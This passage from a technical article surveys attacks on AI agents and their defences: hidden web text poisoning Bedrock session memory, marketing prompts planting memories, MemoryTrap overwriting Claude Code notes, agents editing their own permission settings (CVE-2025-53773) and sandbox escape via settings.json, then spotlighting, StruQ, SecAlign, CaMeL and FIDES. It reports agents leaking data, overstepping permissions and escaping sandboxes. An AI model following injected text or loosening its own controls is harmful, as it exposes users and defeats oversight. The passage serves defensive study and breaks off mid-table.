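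Gemini's precaution failed because the document's text remained in the context after Gemini had summarised it. Piet and colleagues tested a rule that blocks writes after an agent reads mail. A similar rule for documents would have stopped the false memories, but it would also have stopped the user from saving anything genuine in that conversation.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a travel chatbot in 2025 with Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for making agents. It attacked the language model that summarises each session when the session ends. The software adds these summaries to the system instructions of later sessions, and developers can keep them for up to a year.

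In the demonstration, a user gave the chatbot a link to a web page with invisible text. The text imitated the layout of the summariser's prompt, so the summariser treated it as instructions and included it in the summary. The chatbot behaved normally during that session because the text was meant only for the summariser. When the user returned several days later to book a trip, the chatbot made the booking but also used its tool for reading web pages to send the details to an outside server.

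Each user had a separate memory, so the attack affected only the person who shared the link. Unit 42 did not consider this a vulnerability in Bedrock, and reported no change to the product. Amazon responded that developers could easily prevent such attacks by turning on Bedrock Guardrails, a filter that was off in the demonstration. Unit 42 agreed that Bedrock's built-in protections could stop this particular attack, but gave no results with them turned on. One of these protections judges whether the user's input is safe, which may not help much when the input is just a link.

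### Companies that ask to be remembered

The best evidence of real misuse comes from advertising. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts designed to plant promotional memories. The prompts came from 31 real businesses, including one that sold security products, in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and law.

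The companies put the prompts behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opens the user's assistant with the prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for a summary of the page, along with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to favour it in future conversations. Some prompts included whole passages of marketing copy. Website owners can add such buttons with free, ready-made software, which its makers advertise as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

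These were real attempts, but Microsoft did not report how many people clicked the links, how many assistants stored the text or whether the stored text changed any recommendations. Microsoft demonstrated the method by planting a memory for a fictional website. Its more alarming examples, such as a company signing a contract worth millions on biased advice, are hypothetical. How well the prompts worked varied between assistants and over time.

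This method also gets around defences that trust whatever the user writes. The planted request arrives as the user's own message, so software that stores only user text would accept it, and so would an extractor that looks for constraints only in user messages. One of the protections Microsoft lists for Copilot, separating user instructions from outside content, has the same weakness. The others are filters for known injection patterns, continuous monitoring, and a page where users can view and delete saved memories. Microsoft said that several previously reported attacks on Copilot no longer worked.

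### A script that rewrote an agent's notes

A program can also change an agent's memory without getting the model to save anything. Cisco researchers demonstrated this on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in an attack they called MemoryTrap. Claude Code keeps notes about each project in a file called MEMORY.md, and the version Cisco tested loaded the first 200 lines into the system prompt.

The attack begins when a user asks Claude Code to set up an unfamiliar project and approves the installation of its software packages. A script in one package then runs with the user's privileges. In Cisco's demonstration, the script overwrote the memory files of every project on the computer. It also added a hook, a command that runs automatically at a set moment, to the user's global settings. The hook ran before every prompt and added text to the model's input.

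Cisco's researchers first planted a harmless instruction to start every answer with a certain phrase, and Claude Code followed it each time. They then planted false security advice. When they asked where to keep an API key (a password that lets a program use an online service), Claude Code recommended putting it in the project's source code. It gave no warning and advised against the safer alternatives. Cisco points out that planted notes can present insecure practices as project requirements, which would make the notes false constraints.

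Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. It also told Cisco that it considers the computer's user and any scripts running as that user fully trusted, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install. This position has some merit, because a malicious script with the user's privileges could do a lot of damage without changing the agent's memory. But a false note in a memory file may be harder to notice than other damage, and it can affect the agent's advice on every later project.

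The change gives planted notes less authority but doesn't stop a script from overwriting them, so Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026) overstates the fix when it calls the method "remediated". Cisco also reports no change to the hooks, which gave the attacker another way to add text to the model's context.

### Settings that controlled the agent's own permissions

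The hook in MemoryTrap was stored in a settings file, which Claude Code's software reads and the model does not need to see. Settings files can also hold constraints. In 2025, GitHub Copilot's agent mode in the code editor VS Code asked the user before it ran certain commands, but a setting could turn off all these confirmations. As Rehberger describes in Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, this setting could be in the project's own settings file, `.vscode/settings.json`, and the agent could edit project files without approval.

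An attacker could therefore get the agent to change the setting by planting text in source code, a web page or a bug report. Copilot would then run commands on the developer's computer without asking. Rehberger demonstrated this on Windows and macOS by making the agent open the calculator, a standard harmless proof that an attacker can run programs. Two other researchers also found the flaw (CVE-2025-53773).

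MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), the flaw's entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, rates its severity at 7.8 out of 10. It lists no known exploitation as of August 13, 2025, the day after publication. The entry lists the affected product as Visual Studio 2022, in 17.14 versions before 17.14.12, but Rehberger's demonstration used VS Code, a separate Microsoft editor.

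Microsoft released a fix in August 2025, but neither the catalogue entry nor Rehberger's post explains how it works. In September, GitHub (2025) announced a change that directly addresses the underlying weakness. From version 1.104 of VS Code, agent mode asks the user for confirmation before editing certain sensitive files.

In November 2025, Microsoft disclosed that an attacker could bypass this protection through path traversal, in which a file path leads somewhere other than where the check expects. Version 0.32.5 of the Copilot Chat extension fixed this. Microsoft also described a second bypass, in which an attacker with access to a project could add a malicious file and wait for a user to ask Copilot to review it. OSV's *CVE-2026-45482* (2026) lists another path-traversal flaw in Copilot and VS Code, from June 2026, but does not name the security feature it bypassed. Leong's gate had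 to guard against a similar problem with symbolic links.

Claude Code had a comparable flaw, which Anthropic fixed in version 2.1.2 in early 2026. The sandbox, which confines the commands that the agent runs, made one settings file read-only but protected a second, `.claude/settings.json`, only if it existed when Claude Code started. MITRE's *Claude Code Has Sandbox Escape via Persistent Configuration Injection in settings.json* (2026) describes how malicious code inside the sandbox could create the missing file and add a hook to it. The next time Claude Code started, it would run the hook outside the sandbox, with the user's normal privileges. The entry lists no known exploitation.

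### What has to be tamper-proof

In both cases, the software followed its settings, but the agent or the code it ran could change the settings that the check relied on. The attacker therefore did not have to defeat the check itself. These products failed Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be tamper-proof.

Keeping a constraint outside the model's input stops an attacker from persuading the model to ignore it, but the attacker may still get the agent to change the constraint if the agent has write access to it. Suppose the office assistant's email gate reads its list of approved domains from a spreadsheet on the company's shared drive. If the assistant can edit that spreadsheet, a stranger could persuade it by email to add another domain, and the gate would then let the contract through.

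An agent may also get around write protection on the main settings file by changing other files. Rehberger lists several in VS Code projects, including files that define automated tasks and files that connect the agent to external tools. Developers often use more than one agent in the same project, so one agent could loosen another's permissions. The Claude Code flaw shows that files that do not exist yet can also be a problem.

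The check also has to happen before the change takes effect. Copilot saved its edits to disk immediately, so a developer who reviewed them afterwards could have been too late to stop a command from running.

### Current protections for settings files

Vendors have since listed files that agents should not change freely. Anthropic's list for Claude Code, in its 2026 documentation, includes the agent's own settings, VS Code's project settings, Git's internal files and the scripts that run when a user opens a terminal. A user cannot approve changes to these files in advance with a general permission rule.

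Claude Code's response to an agent's attempt to change a settings file depends on the permission mode. According to Anthropic, it asks the user in manual mode, refuses in a mode that never asks questions, and allows the change in a mode that bypasses permissions. In auto mode, a second language model, called the classifier, decides. Recent versions start in auto mode by default in the terminal and VS Code, so many users now rely on a model to protect the settings.

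The classifier receives the user's messages and most of the agent's proposed actions, but not the results of tool calls, so text on a malicious web page cannot reach it directly. It can still make mistakes, and Anthropic warns that auto mode does not guarantee safety. Users who want a fixed rule can start a restricted session, in which the classifier cannot approve changes to protected files. Another setting stops Claude Code's file-editing tools from changing settings files in any mode.

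Claude Code also prevents a project's own settings from starting a session in auto mode or in the mode that bypasses permissions. Only a user's own settings, an administrator's settings or a command at launch can turn these modes on. This limits the damage from attacks like the one on Copilot, even if an agent manages to edit the project's file.

VS Code lets users list the files that need approval before an agent edits them. An example list in Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes* covers both the project's settings and files that often hold passwords. But Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that this approval step can miss changes made by terminal commands or other tools, and that automatic-approval modes can skip it. For terminal commands, Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* recommends a sandbox, which still applies when the user has turned off confirmations.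 Organisations can require the sandbox through centrally managed settings.

A sandbox that includes the whole project can leave the same files exposed. Docker's *Workspace trust* explains that agents in Docker sandboxes can change any file in the project, including editor settings and scripts that Git runs automatically, and that the changes appear on the user's computer immediately. Docker advises users to review these files the way they would review code from an untrusted contributor.

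### Memory files remain easier to change

Claude Code protects its memory less strictly than its settings. In an ordinary session, the agent can update the notes in its memory directory without asking, because they are exempt from the rules for protected files. This exemption is probably for convenience, since a user who had to approve every note might turn the feature off.

Anthropic describes memory as "context, not enforced configuration" and advises users to block actions with a hook instead. Elsewhere in the documentation, it explains that the software, not the model, enforces permission rules. A false note therefore cannot grant the agent a permission, but it can change how the agent uses the permissions it has. For example, an agent with permission to edit source code can follow a planted note about where to put an API key without further approval.

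## Separating constraints from data inside the model

A planted note can do harm because the model reads it in the same token sequence as its real instructions. Since 2024, researchers have tried to change the model itself so that it can read untrusted text without following instructions in it. If this worked reliably, it would matter much less where a company kept its constraints.

### Marking outside text

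Spotlighting is the simplest method because it needs no training. The software changes outside text before the model reads it, and the system prompt describes the change and tells the model never to obey text that looks like this. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, describe three versions:

- delimiting: symbols such as << and >> go around the document;
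- datamarking: a special character replaces every space, so a line in an email becomes "Send^the^contract^to^Dana";
- encoding: the software converts the text to a code such as base64, which capable models can read directly.

In tests on 1,000 documents with hidden instructions to reply with a single keyword, datamarking reduced the attack success rate from about half to 3.1% when GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents, and encoding reduced it to zero. Delimiters only halved the original rate, and an attacker who knows the delimiters can type them into an email. Encoding also made GPT-3.5 Turbo worse at ordinary tasks, though GPT-4 handled encoded text well.

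Those models are long out of date, and later work casts doubt on the explanation. Hines and colleagues intended the marks as a continuous signal of where the text came from. Google tried a version that inserts a marker every eight characters, and *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) concludes that it works mainly by breaking up the attack's tokens. The benefit also varies between models. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (Pai, 2026) tested injections written in the style of professional documents. Delimiters reduced their success rate from 14% to 7% on Claude Haiku 4.5 but made no real difference on Llama 3.1 8B.

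### Training on ranked sources

A developer can instead train the model to give some sources priority over others. For *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to give the system message the highest priority, followed by the user's messages, the model's own outputs, and tool results.

The model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction that is compatible with the higher-ranked ones. If a user asks, a car-sales chatbot should switch to Spanish but should not sell a car for $1. To teach the model to follow compatible instructions, the researchers split requests such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. To teach it to ignore conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen them.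 They treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as conflicting, so an office assistant trained this way should summarise an email that says "forward the inbox to Bob" without forwarding anything.

The trained model was much better at resisting attempts to extract its system prompt. It was also better at resisting jailbreaks, in which users try to get past a model's safety training, even though the new training data contained no jailbreaks. However, it refused some harmless requests.

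Developers still train models on ranked roles. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and treats violations of the top levels as more serious. But ranking works only if the software labels each piece of text correctly. As *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out, if a stranger's text gets a privileged label, the training makes the model more likely to obey that text.

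### Separate channels for instructions and data

*StruQ* (2024) divides the model's input into a prompt part and a data part. Ordinary software marks the boundary with reserved tokens and deletes any copies of those tokens from the data, so an attacker cannot fake the boundary. The developers then fine-tune the model on examples that all have an instruction in the prompt, and some also have one in the data. The target response always obeys only the prompt.

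*SecAlign* (2024) keeps the two channels but trains the model on pairs of better and worse responses. In one example, the prompt asks for a Python function and the data reads "Determine whether a number is prime. Do dinosaurs exist?" The better response is the function, and the worse one answers the question about dinosaurs. Software can produce such examples by joining pieces of text, so people don't need to label them.

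Both methods reduced the success rate of handwritten attacks to nearly zero, according to *May I have your Attention?* (2025), which presents new attacks on them. SecAlign also stopped almost all attacks from GCG, an automated search that uses the model's gradients to find effective attack text.

### A different representation for data

Delimiters mark only the edges of a document, so in the middle of a long email the model still has to work out from context whether a word belongs to an instruction or to data. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov et al., 2025) marks every token as one or the other.

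A language model begins by converting each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. ASIDE leaves the embeddings of instruction tokens alone and rotates those of data tokens by 90 degrees, taking the numbers two at a time:

instruction: (a, b) stays (a, b)

data: (a, b) becomes (−b, a)

If the embedding of "forward" starts with (0.3, 0.8) when the employee writes the word, it would start with (−0.8, 0.3) when the word appears in a stranger's email. The software chooses which version to use, so nothing written in the email can change that choice. Ordinary fine-tuning, with no examples of attacks, then teaches the model to use the two versions.

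Zverev and colleagues measure the effect with a separation score from their earlier work. They take a task with some data and add a probe, a short unrelated instruction whose effect is easy to spot in the answer. They run the model once with the probe among the instructions and once with it in the data.

separation = (probes obeyed as instructions but not as data) / (probes obeyed as instructions)

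If a model obeys 80 of 100 probes when they appear as instructions, and still obeys 20 of those 80 when they appear as data, its score is 60/80, or 75%. Dividing by 80 instead of 100 means the model gets no credit for probes it cannot carry out.

On models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, ASIDE raised this score by 12 to 44 percentage points compared with fine-tuning that used delimiters. Its effect on attacks was less consistent. In Llama 3.1 8B, the attack success rate fell from 14% to 4% on one set of indirect injections, but only from 51% to 47% on another. A simple classifier could tell instructions from data perfectly in the first layer of the same model, so a model can represent this difference without reliably acting on it. The tests covered only single exchanges, not agents that work through many steps.

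### What adaptive attacks did to these defences

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences, including StruQ and Meta SecAlign, a successor to SecAlign. The table gives the best automated result against each defence. The benchmarks differ, so the rates cannot be used to rank the defences.

| Type of defence | Defence | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
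| Prompt wording | RPO | 98% |
| Training | StruQ | every case tested |
| Training | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
| Filters | PIGuard | 71% |
| Checks the attacker should not know about | Data Sentinel | every case tested |
| Checks the attacker should not know about | MELON | 95% |

RPO and Circuit Breakers protect against jailbreaks, and the others protect against prompt injection. Meta SecAlign reported that AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded 2% of the time.

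The attack on StruQ worked without the reserved tokens. It placed text in the data channel that read like a system prompt and claimed that every answer had to begin with a validation token. A successful attack on Prompt Sandwiching presented the attacker's goal as a step the agent had to complete before the user's task. Repeating the user's request does not help against this, because the model treats the attacker's goal as part of that request.

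On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed collection of attacks does not generalise. In image recognition, real robustness came from training in which new attacks were searched for throughout.

### Newer training methods

Training a model to ignore instructions in outside text can also make it less useful, because such text often contains guidance the agent needs. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must change a password and can retrieve the verification code with its tools. The original model enters the code and finishes the task. After earlier kinds of defensive training, the model stops and asks the user for the code, even though it was told to complete the task alone.

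RAISED, from October 2026, trains a model to behave as if the injection were absent. A frozen copy of the model invents small tool-use tasks, solves them, and writes injections for the tool results. A second copy reads the same history with or without the injections and learns to match the frozen copy's predictions on the clean version. At each token, training minimises

D(q(next token | clean history) ‖ p(next token | clean or injected history))

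where q is the frozen copy, p is the copy in training, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Many of the invented tasks require the agent to follow legitimate guidance in a tool result, so a model that ignored all such guidance would score badly.

The table shows results for the open model Gemma-4-12B. AgentDyn is a benchmark of longer tasks in which outside content can include instructions that the agent should follow. SecAlign++ is the method used to train Meta SecAlign.

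| Defence | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDojo: benign utility | AgentDyn: attack success | AgentDyn: benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 84.5% | 53.4% | 61.7% |
| Spotlighting | 43.9% | 80.4% | 54.6% | 61.7% |
| SecAlign++ | 1.1% | 77.3% | 1.0% | 45.6% |
| RAISED | 1.0% | 83.5% | 1.6% | 60.0% |

RAISED clearly preserves more usefulness than SecAlign++. These results don't show whether it is any more secure, because the attacks are static, and Meta SecAlign also did very well against static attacks before Nasr and colleagues broke it. Dhouib and colleagues tried an automated adaptive attacker, but in most configurations it never received any reward, so it had nothing to learn from. They rightly do not count this as evidence of robustness.

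The results also depend heavily on the starting model. With no defence, attacks on Qwen3.8-27B, a stronger open model, succeeded only 5.8% of the time on AgentDojo. Spotlighting reduced this to 0.9%, the same rate as with RAISED, although spotlighting had slightly increased the rate on Gemma.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested both static and adaptive attacks in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. For the small model Qwen3-4B, the most successful attack on each existing defence had an average success rate of 21.7% among static attacks and 41.8% among adaptive ones. These figures probably overstate the difference, because the static attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable.

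Their own method, RETA, trains the model to reason at each step about whether its next action follows from the user's request. Another model generates the training attacks and earns extra reward for finding new strategies. Six adaptive attacks each succeeded less than 10% of the time, with averages of 2.9% and 3.8% on two small models. This is the best evidence so far that training can help against an attacker who adapts. This check is less useful when an employee says "deal with whatever is in my inbox", because almost any action could follow from that request.

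Commercial models are also becoming more resistant, as Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.1 show. But an attacker who can keep trying in a weak setting may still succeed, as the results for Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface showed.

### Constraints that only a model can apply

Despite these failures, there is a good case for improving the model itself, because many constraints are hard to turn into code. One training example from Wallace and colleagues is a budgeting chatbot that must be friendly and non-judgmental and "never offer professional financial advice". A program can check whether an email address belongs to the company, but it cannot easily tell a budgeting tip from financial advice. The office assistant might have similar rules, such as not discussing redundancies with people who don't need to know.

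A model can also apply a constraint to situations that the constraint's author did not foresee. For example, a well-trained model might infer that the employee would not want the salary file sent to all staff, even though the rule about addresses allows it. The same flexibility lets it use a verification code from an email while ignoring a request to forward the inbox.

Training makes sense as one layer of defence, particularly for rules that no program can check, but nobody can put a reliable upper limit on how often the model will fail. For a rule as simple as "email only company addresses", a company can get a firmer guarantee by restricting what the agent can do.

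### Restricting the model's output

Spotlighting and the training methods are meant to influence how the model interprets its input. *Only What You've Signed Up For* (Cardei, Pinto and colleagues, October 2026) presents CoDA, a system that instead restricts what the model can write. The model still reads the malicious text and may be misled by it, but CoDA removes forbidden tool calls while the model is generating them.

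CoDA works with diffusion language models. Most language models write one token after another, whereas a diffusion model starts with a sequence of noise or blanks and refines the whole sequence over many steps. At each step, CoDA does the following:

1. The model predicts a probability for every possible token at every position.
2. The software takes the most likely token at each position to form a draft, and finds the parts that the policy covers, such as the tool name and the recipient.
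3. It suppresses values that the policy forbids and rescales the remaining probabilities. The result is the permitted distribution closest to the model's own, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.
4. The model uses the corrected probabilities in its next round of refinement.

Suppose the employee asks the assistant to send a report to Alice or Bob, and an injection names Eve. If the model gives Eve a probability of 0.7, Alice 0.2 and Bob 0.1, CoDA removes Eve, leaving Alice with 2/3 and Bob with 1/3. Names can span several tokens, so the software checks complete values. Otherwise, it might combine the start of "Alice" with the end of "Bob". If the software corrects a tool's name, it can make the model regenerate the arguments written for the old tool.

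The policy for each task lists the permitted tools and the types of constraint that apply. The software sets the policy before the agent reads any outside text and does not change it during the task. In one test, the user asked the agent to refund a particular bank account. Claude Opus 5, acting as the policy selector, allowed only two tools, one for viewing recent transactions and one for sending money, and allowed transfers only to the account in the request.

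Cardei and colleagues tested CoDA on AgentDojo with an automated attacker that had 100 attempts per scenario. They compared policies chosen by three language models with policies that people had revised and checked over several rounds. For the model DiffusionGemma, the table shows the attack success rate followed by the share of user tasks completed under attack.

| Environment | No policy | Hand-checked policy | Policy chosen by a language model |
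|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | 95% / 63% | 0% / 67% | 0% / 48–52% |
| Workspace | 29% / 50% | 0% / 52% | 0% / 46–54% |
| Travel | 74% / 25% | 0% / 69% | 0% / 60–66% |
| Banking | 78% / 54% | 0% / 44% | 9–13% / 51–55% |

The hand-checked policies also stopped every attack on a second diffusion model, LLaDA-2 Mini. When language models chose the policies instead, attacks on it succeeded in 8% to 14% of banking cases and up to 4% of Slack cases. Cardei and colleagues treat the hand-checked policies as an upper bound, since an ordinary company could not refine a policy by hand for every request. A language model can write a policy in 5 to 9 seconds for a few cents at most.

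The banking failures probably have a lot to do with where the agent gets the recipient's details. If the user asks it to pay a bill, the account number may be in the bill. CoDA's banking constraint cannot use values from files, so it does not restrict the recipient when the request names none. The hand-checked policies may have avoided this by withholding the payment tool more often, which would fit the lower share of tasks completed.

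A correct policy also fails to block some attacks. In banking, the constraints cover recipients and new passwords but not amounts. In the refund example, an injection could not redirect the payment, but it might increase the amount if the attacker owned the account. CoDA does not handle open-ended rules that require judgement, such as the one about financial advice.

Cardei and colleagues also compared CoDA with a guardrail that relies on a prompted language model, Qwen3. In banking, attacks got past the guardrail 6% of the time, less often than with any of the automatically chosen policies, and the agent completed 56% of tasks. In Slack, the guardrail failed 5% of the time, while the automatically chosen policies never did. Enforcing constraints outside the prompt is therefore not always safer than prompting a model to enforce them, because the policy can have gaps.

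Applying the hand-checked policy only at the last step stopped almost as many attacks on DiffusionGemma, with attacks succeeding 0% to 2% of the time. But the agent completed only 35% of Slack tasks and no banking tasks, probably because the model had no chance to adapt the rest of its output. Enforcing the policy at every step therefore mainly helps the agent complete more tasks. A policy gate that returns a refusal and lets the agent try again might also recover some of the lost tasks, but the experiment did not include one.

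CoDA needs access to the model's probabilities as the model generates text. Companies that use a model through a commercial service often lack this access, so they would need a check outside the model or a design such as CaMeL, in which the model plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text.

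## CaMeL: planning before untrusted text is read

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the agent's actions. That model writes its plan as a short program before the agent opens any email. Ordinary software then runs the program and checks each tool call.

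### Two models and an interpreter

CaMeL builds on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which divides an agent's work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, while a quarantined model with no tools reads any untrusted text. The privileged model never reads that text or the quarantined model's answer, which it refers to by a name such as `$email-summary-1`.

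*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains a gap that the CaMeL researchers found in this pattern. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, and an attacker who can add text to the notes may get it to return a different one, so that the privileged model sends the document to the wrong person.

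CaMeL closes this gap by tracking where each value came from:

1. The planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a program in a restricted version of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, it calls a reading model. This model has no tools and returns a value of a fixed type, such as an email address.
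4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value derived from other values inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that examines the call and the labels on its arguments and allows or denies it.

### The office assistant's program

Suppose the employee tells the office assistant, "Priya's last email asks for the draft contract. Send it to the address she gives." The planning model might write:

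```
email = get_last_email(sender_name="Priya")
address = ask_reader("Where should the contract go?",
                     email, output=EmailAddress)
draft = get_file("draft contract")
send_email(recipient=address,
           subject="Draft contract",
           attachment=draft)
```

The email is really from a stranger using Priya's name. It gives an outside address and also tells the assistant to forward the salary file. When the program reaches its last line, the interpreter holds these values:

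| Value | Content | Source | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `email` | The stranger's message | An outside sender | The employee and the sender |
| `address` | priya@mail.example | The email, through the reading model | The employee and the sender |
| `draft` | The draft contract | The company's shared drive | The legal team |
| Subject line | "Draft contract" | The employee's request | Anyone |

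The instruction about the salary file has no effect because the program contains no step that fetches or sends that file. The false address reaches the email tool's arguments, but the policy blocks the call because the address's domain differs from the company's. Neither model needs to read the rule about company addresses, so the email cannot make either of them ignore it.

The labels allow finer rules than a check on domains. If the stranger had given the address of an all-staff mailing list, the message would have passed that check. A second policy could compare the recipient with the people allowed to read the attachment, and would block the call because only the legal team may read the draft. A stricter policy could require the recipient's address to come from a trusted source. The assistant then could not use any address it found in an email, even a correct one sent by Priya, unless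 the employee approved it.

### Control flow and data flow

The two attacks in the stranger's email target different parts of the program. The request for the salary file is an attack on control flow, meaning which tools run, in what order and under what conditions. The false address is an attack on data flow, meaning the values that pass between those tools.

CaMeL protects control flow by isolating the planner. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) define the resulting guarantee, control-flow integrity, to mean that the agent only ever follows a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. This holds even if the attacker completely controls the reading model's answers. Data flow has no such general protection, because CaMeL blocks a harmful value only if some policy forbids it.

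Outside text can also affect which part of a plan runs. Suppose the employee says, "If Priya has approved the draft, send it to all staff; otherwise, return it to me." A forged approval would make the program send the draft to everyone. The attacker would then have chosen between two steps the employee authorised, without adding a new one.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner cannot see the screen, so it must prepare for many possibilities, such as a web page that opens with a cookie notice. The researchers hid a fake cookie notice in an advertisement. When the program asked the reading model to find a cookie notice, the model returned the position of the fake one, and the agent clicked through to the attacker's site. Plans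 for these tasks averaged about 40 branches, compared with about 4 on AgentDojo, so an attacker has many more places to try this. Policies also help less here, because "click at this position" could mean almost anything.

### What the guarantee assumes

CaMeL's guarantee holds only if the user's request, the system prompt and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. The "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found would violate this assumption, because a company's text arrives as the user's own message. The interpreter must also label sources correctly, and the policies must cover every tool call that could do harm. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* acknowledges that someone has to write and maintain these policies, and that users who receive too many approval requests may start approving everything.

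Even when all of this holds, a permitted value can be false. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an invoice for $500 with a hidden instruction to report the total as $50. If the employee asks for a summary, the program runs as planned and the summary contains the wrong figure. The label correctly records that the figure came from the invoice but does not show whether the figure is right. A policy could forbid the assistant from passing on anything derived from untrusted text, but the assistant could then no longer summarise email.

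CaMeL also checks each policy only when the program reaches the tool call, so a long task may fail at its last step. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the program before it runs. It converts the program into a map of possible steps and searches every path for a violation, such as a message to an address from an untrusted source. Under a rule against such messages, it would reject the office assistant's program before the assistant opened any mail, and the planner could then try a different plan. It can also enforce rules about a whole task that CaMeL's policies cannot easily express, such as requiring the agent to close every ticket it opens. However, it may reject some safe programs because it assumes loops can run any number of times.

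### The cost in completed tasks

In the original tests, CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Other researchers have measured a much larger drop. In tests for *Kairos*, with CaMeL's policies switched on, attacks succeeded 0.4% of the time, and the agent completed 40.4% of tasks when not under attack, compared with 87.0% without a defence. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL and that the agent completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. Both papers propose competing defences, so the researchers had less reason to optimise CaMeL, and the models and settings also differed. The security results are similar, but the share of tasks completed depends a lot on the setup.

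CaMeL completes fewer tasks partly because it plans without seeing any results. An ordinary agent can work out a tool's output format by looking at the output, but CaMeL's planner has to write the code that handles the output before seeing it. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore had to add a description of the output format to every tool. In their tests on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks for teams of agents, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They set no policies, so the drop comes entirely from separating planning from reading.

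A better planner cannot help when the plan depends on text the planner is not allowed to read. If the employee says "do everything on my to-do list", the planner cannot choose the tools in advance because they depend on what is on the list. The benchmark *AgentDyn* (2026) has many such tasks, and *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the CaMeL configurations tested on it completed none. Ma and colleagues found that ordinary agents were most vulnerable on these requests, so some of CaMeL's security comes from being unable to do the riskiest tasks.

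Chang and colleagues tested CaMeL with a more recent model, GPT-5.6-Luna. They took 40 cases from AgentDojo's workspace environment. In these cases, the undefended model completed every task and resisted every attack. They then had another model rewrite the attacks so that each one concerned the same subject as the user's task, took effect only under a stated condition, and changed the content of an action without adding a new one. The rewritten attacks target data flow, where CaMeL's protection is weakest.

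The rewritten attacks succeeded in seven of 40 cases (17.5%) with no defence and in one (2.5%) with CaMeL. CaMeL had the lowest attack success rate of the defences tested, but with it the agent completed only 27.5% of the users' tasks. With PromptArmor, the filter based on a language model, three attacks succeeded and the agent completed 90% of tasks. With so few cases, the difference between one successful attack and three could easily be due to chance, but the difference in completed tasks is far too large for that. A company could reasonably prefer the filter for low-stakes work, but a filter gives no guarantee against an attacker who keeps trying.

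### FIDES: deciding one step at a time

Microsoft's FIDES uses similar labels but lets the planner see some results and choose its next action as it goes. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data two labels. The integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted. The confidentiality label lists the people who may read it. Combining data makes both labels stricter:

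trusted + untrusted = untrusted

{Ana, Ben, Cal} + {Ben, Cal, Dora} = {Ben, Cal}

If Ana, Ben and Cal may read one document, and Ben, Cal and Dora may read another, only Ben and Cal may read a summary of both.

Two policies use these labels. The agent may take an action with consequences, such as making a payment, only if untrusted text did not influence the decision. It may send a message only if every recipient is allowed to read the contents.

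With an ordinary agent, these policies would block most useful work as soon as the agent read one untrusted email, because every later decision would depend on a history that includes the email. FIDES therefore replaces untrusted fields with variables. The planner might see an email's date but only a variable name in place of its body. It can pass the variable to another tool or have a separate reading model process it.

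Sometimes the planner needs information from the hidden text. If the employee asks the office assistant to add any meeting requested in the latest email to the calendar, the planner's next step depends on whether the email contains a request. FIDES can restrict the reading model's answer to "true" or "false". An attacker may be able to make the answer wrong, but cannot put an instruction in it. A policy can allow the planner to act on such an answer even though it came from untrusted text.

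Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack and, from separate tests, the number of injections that succeeded.

| Planner | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful injections |
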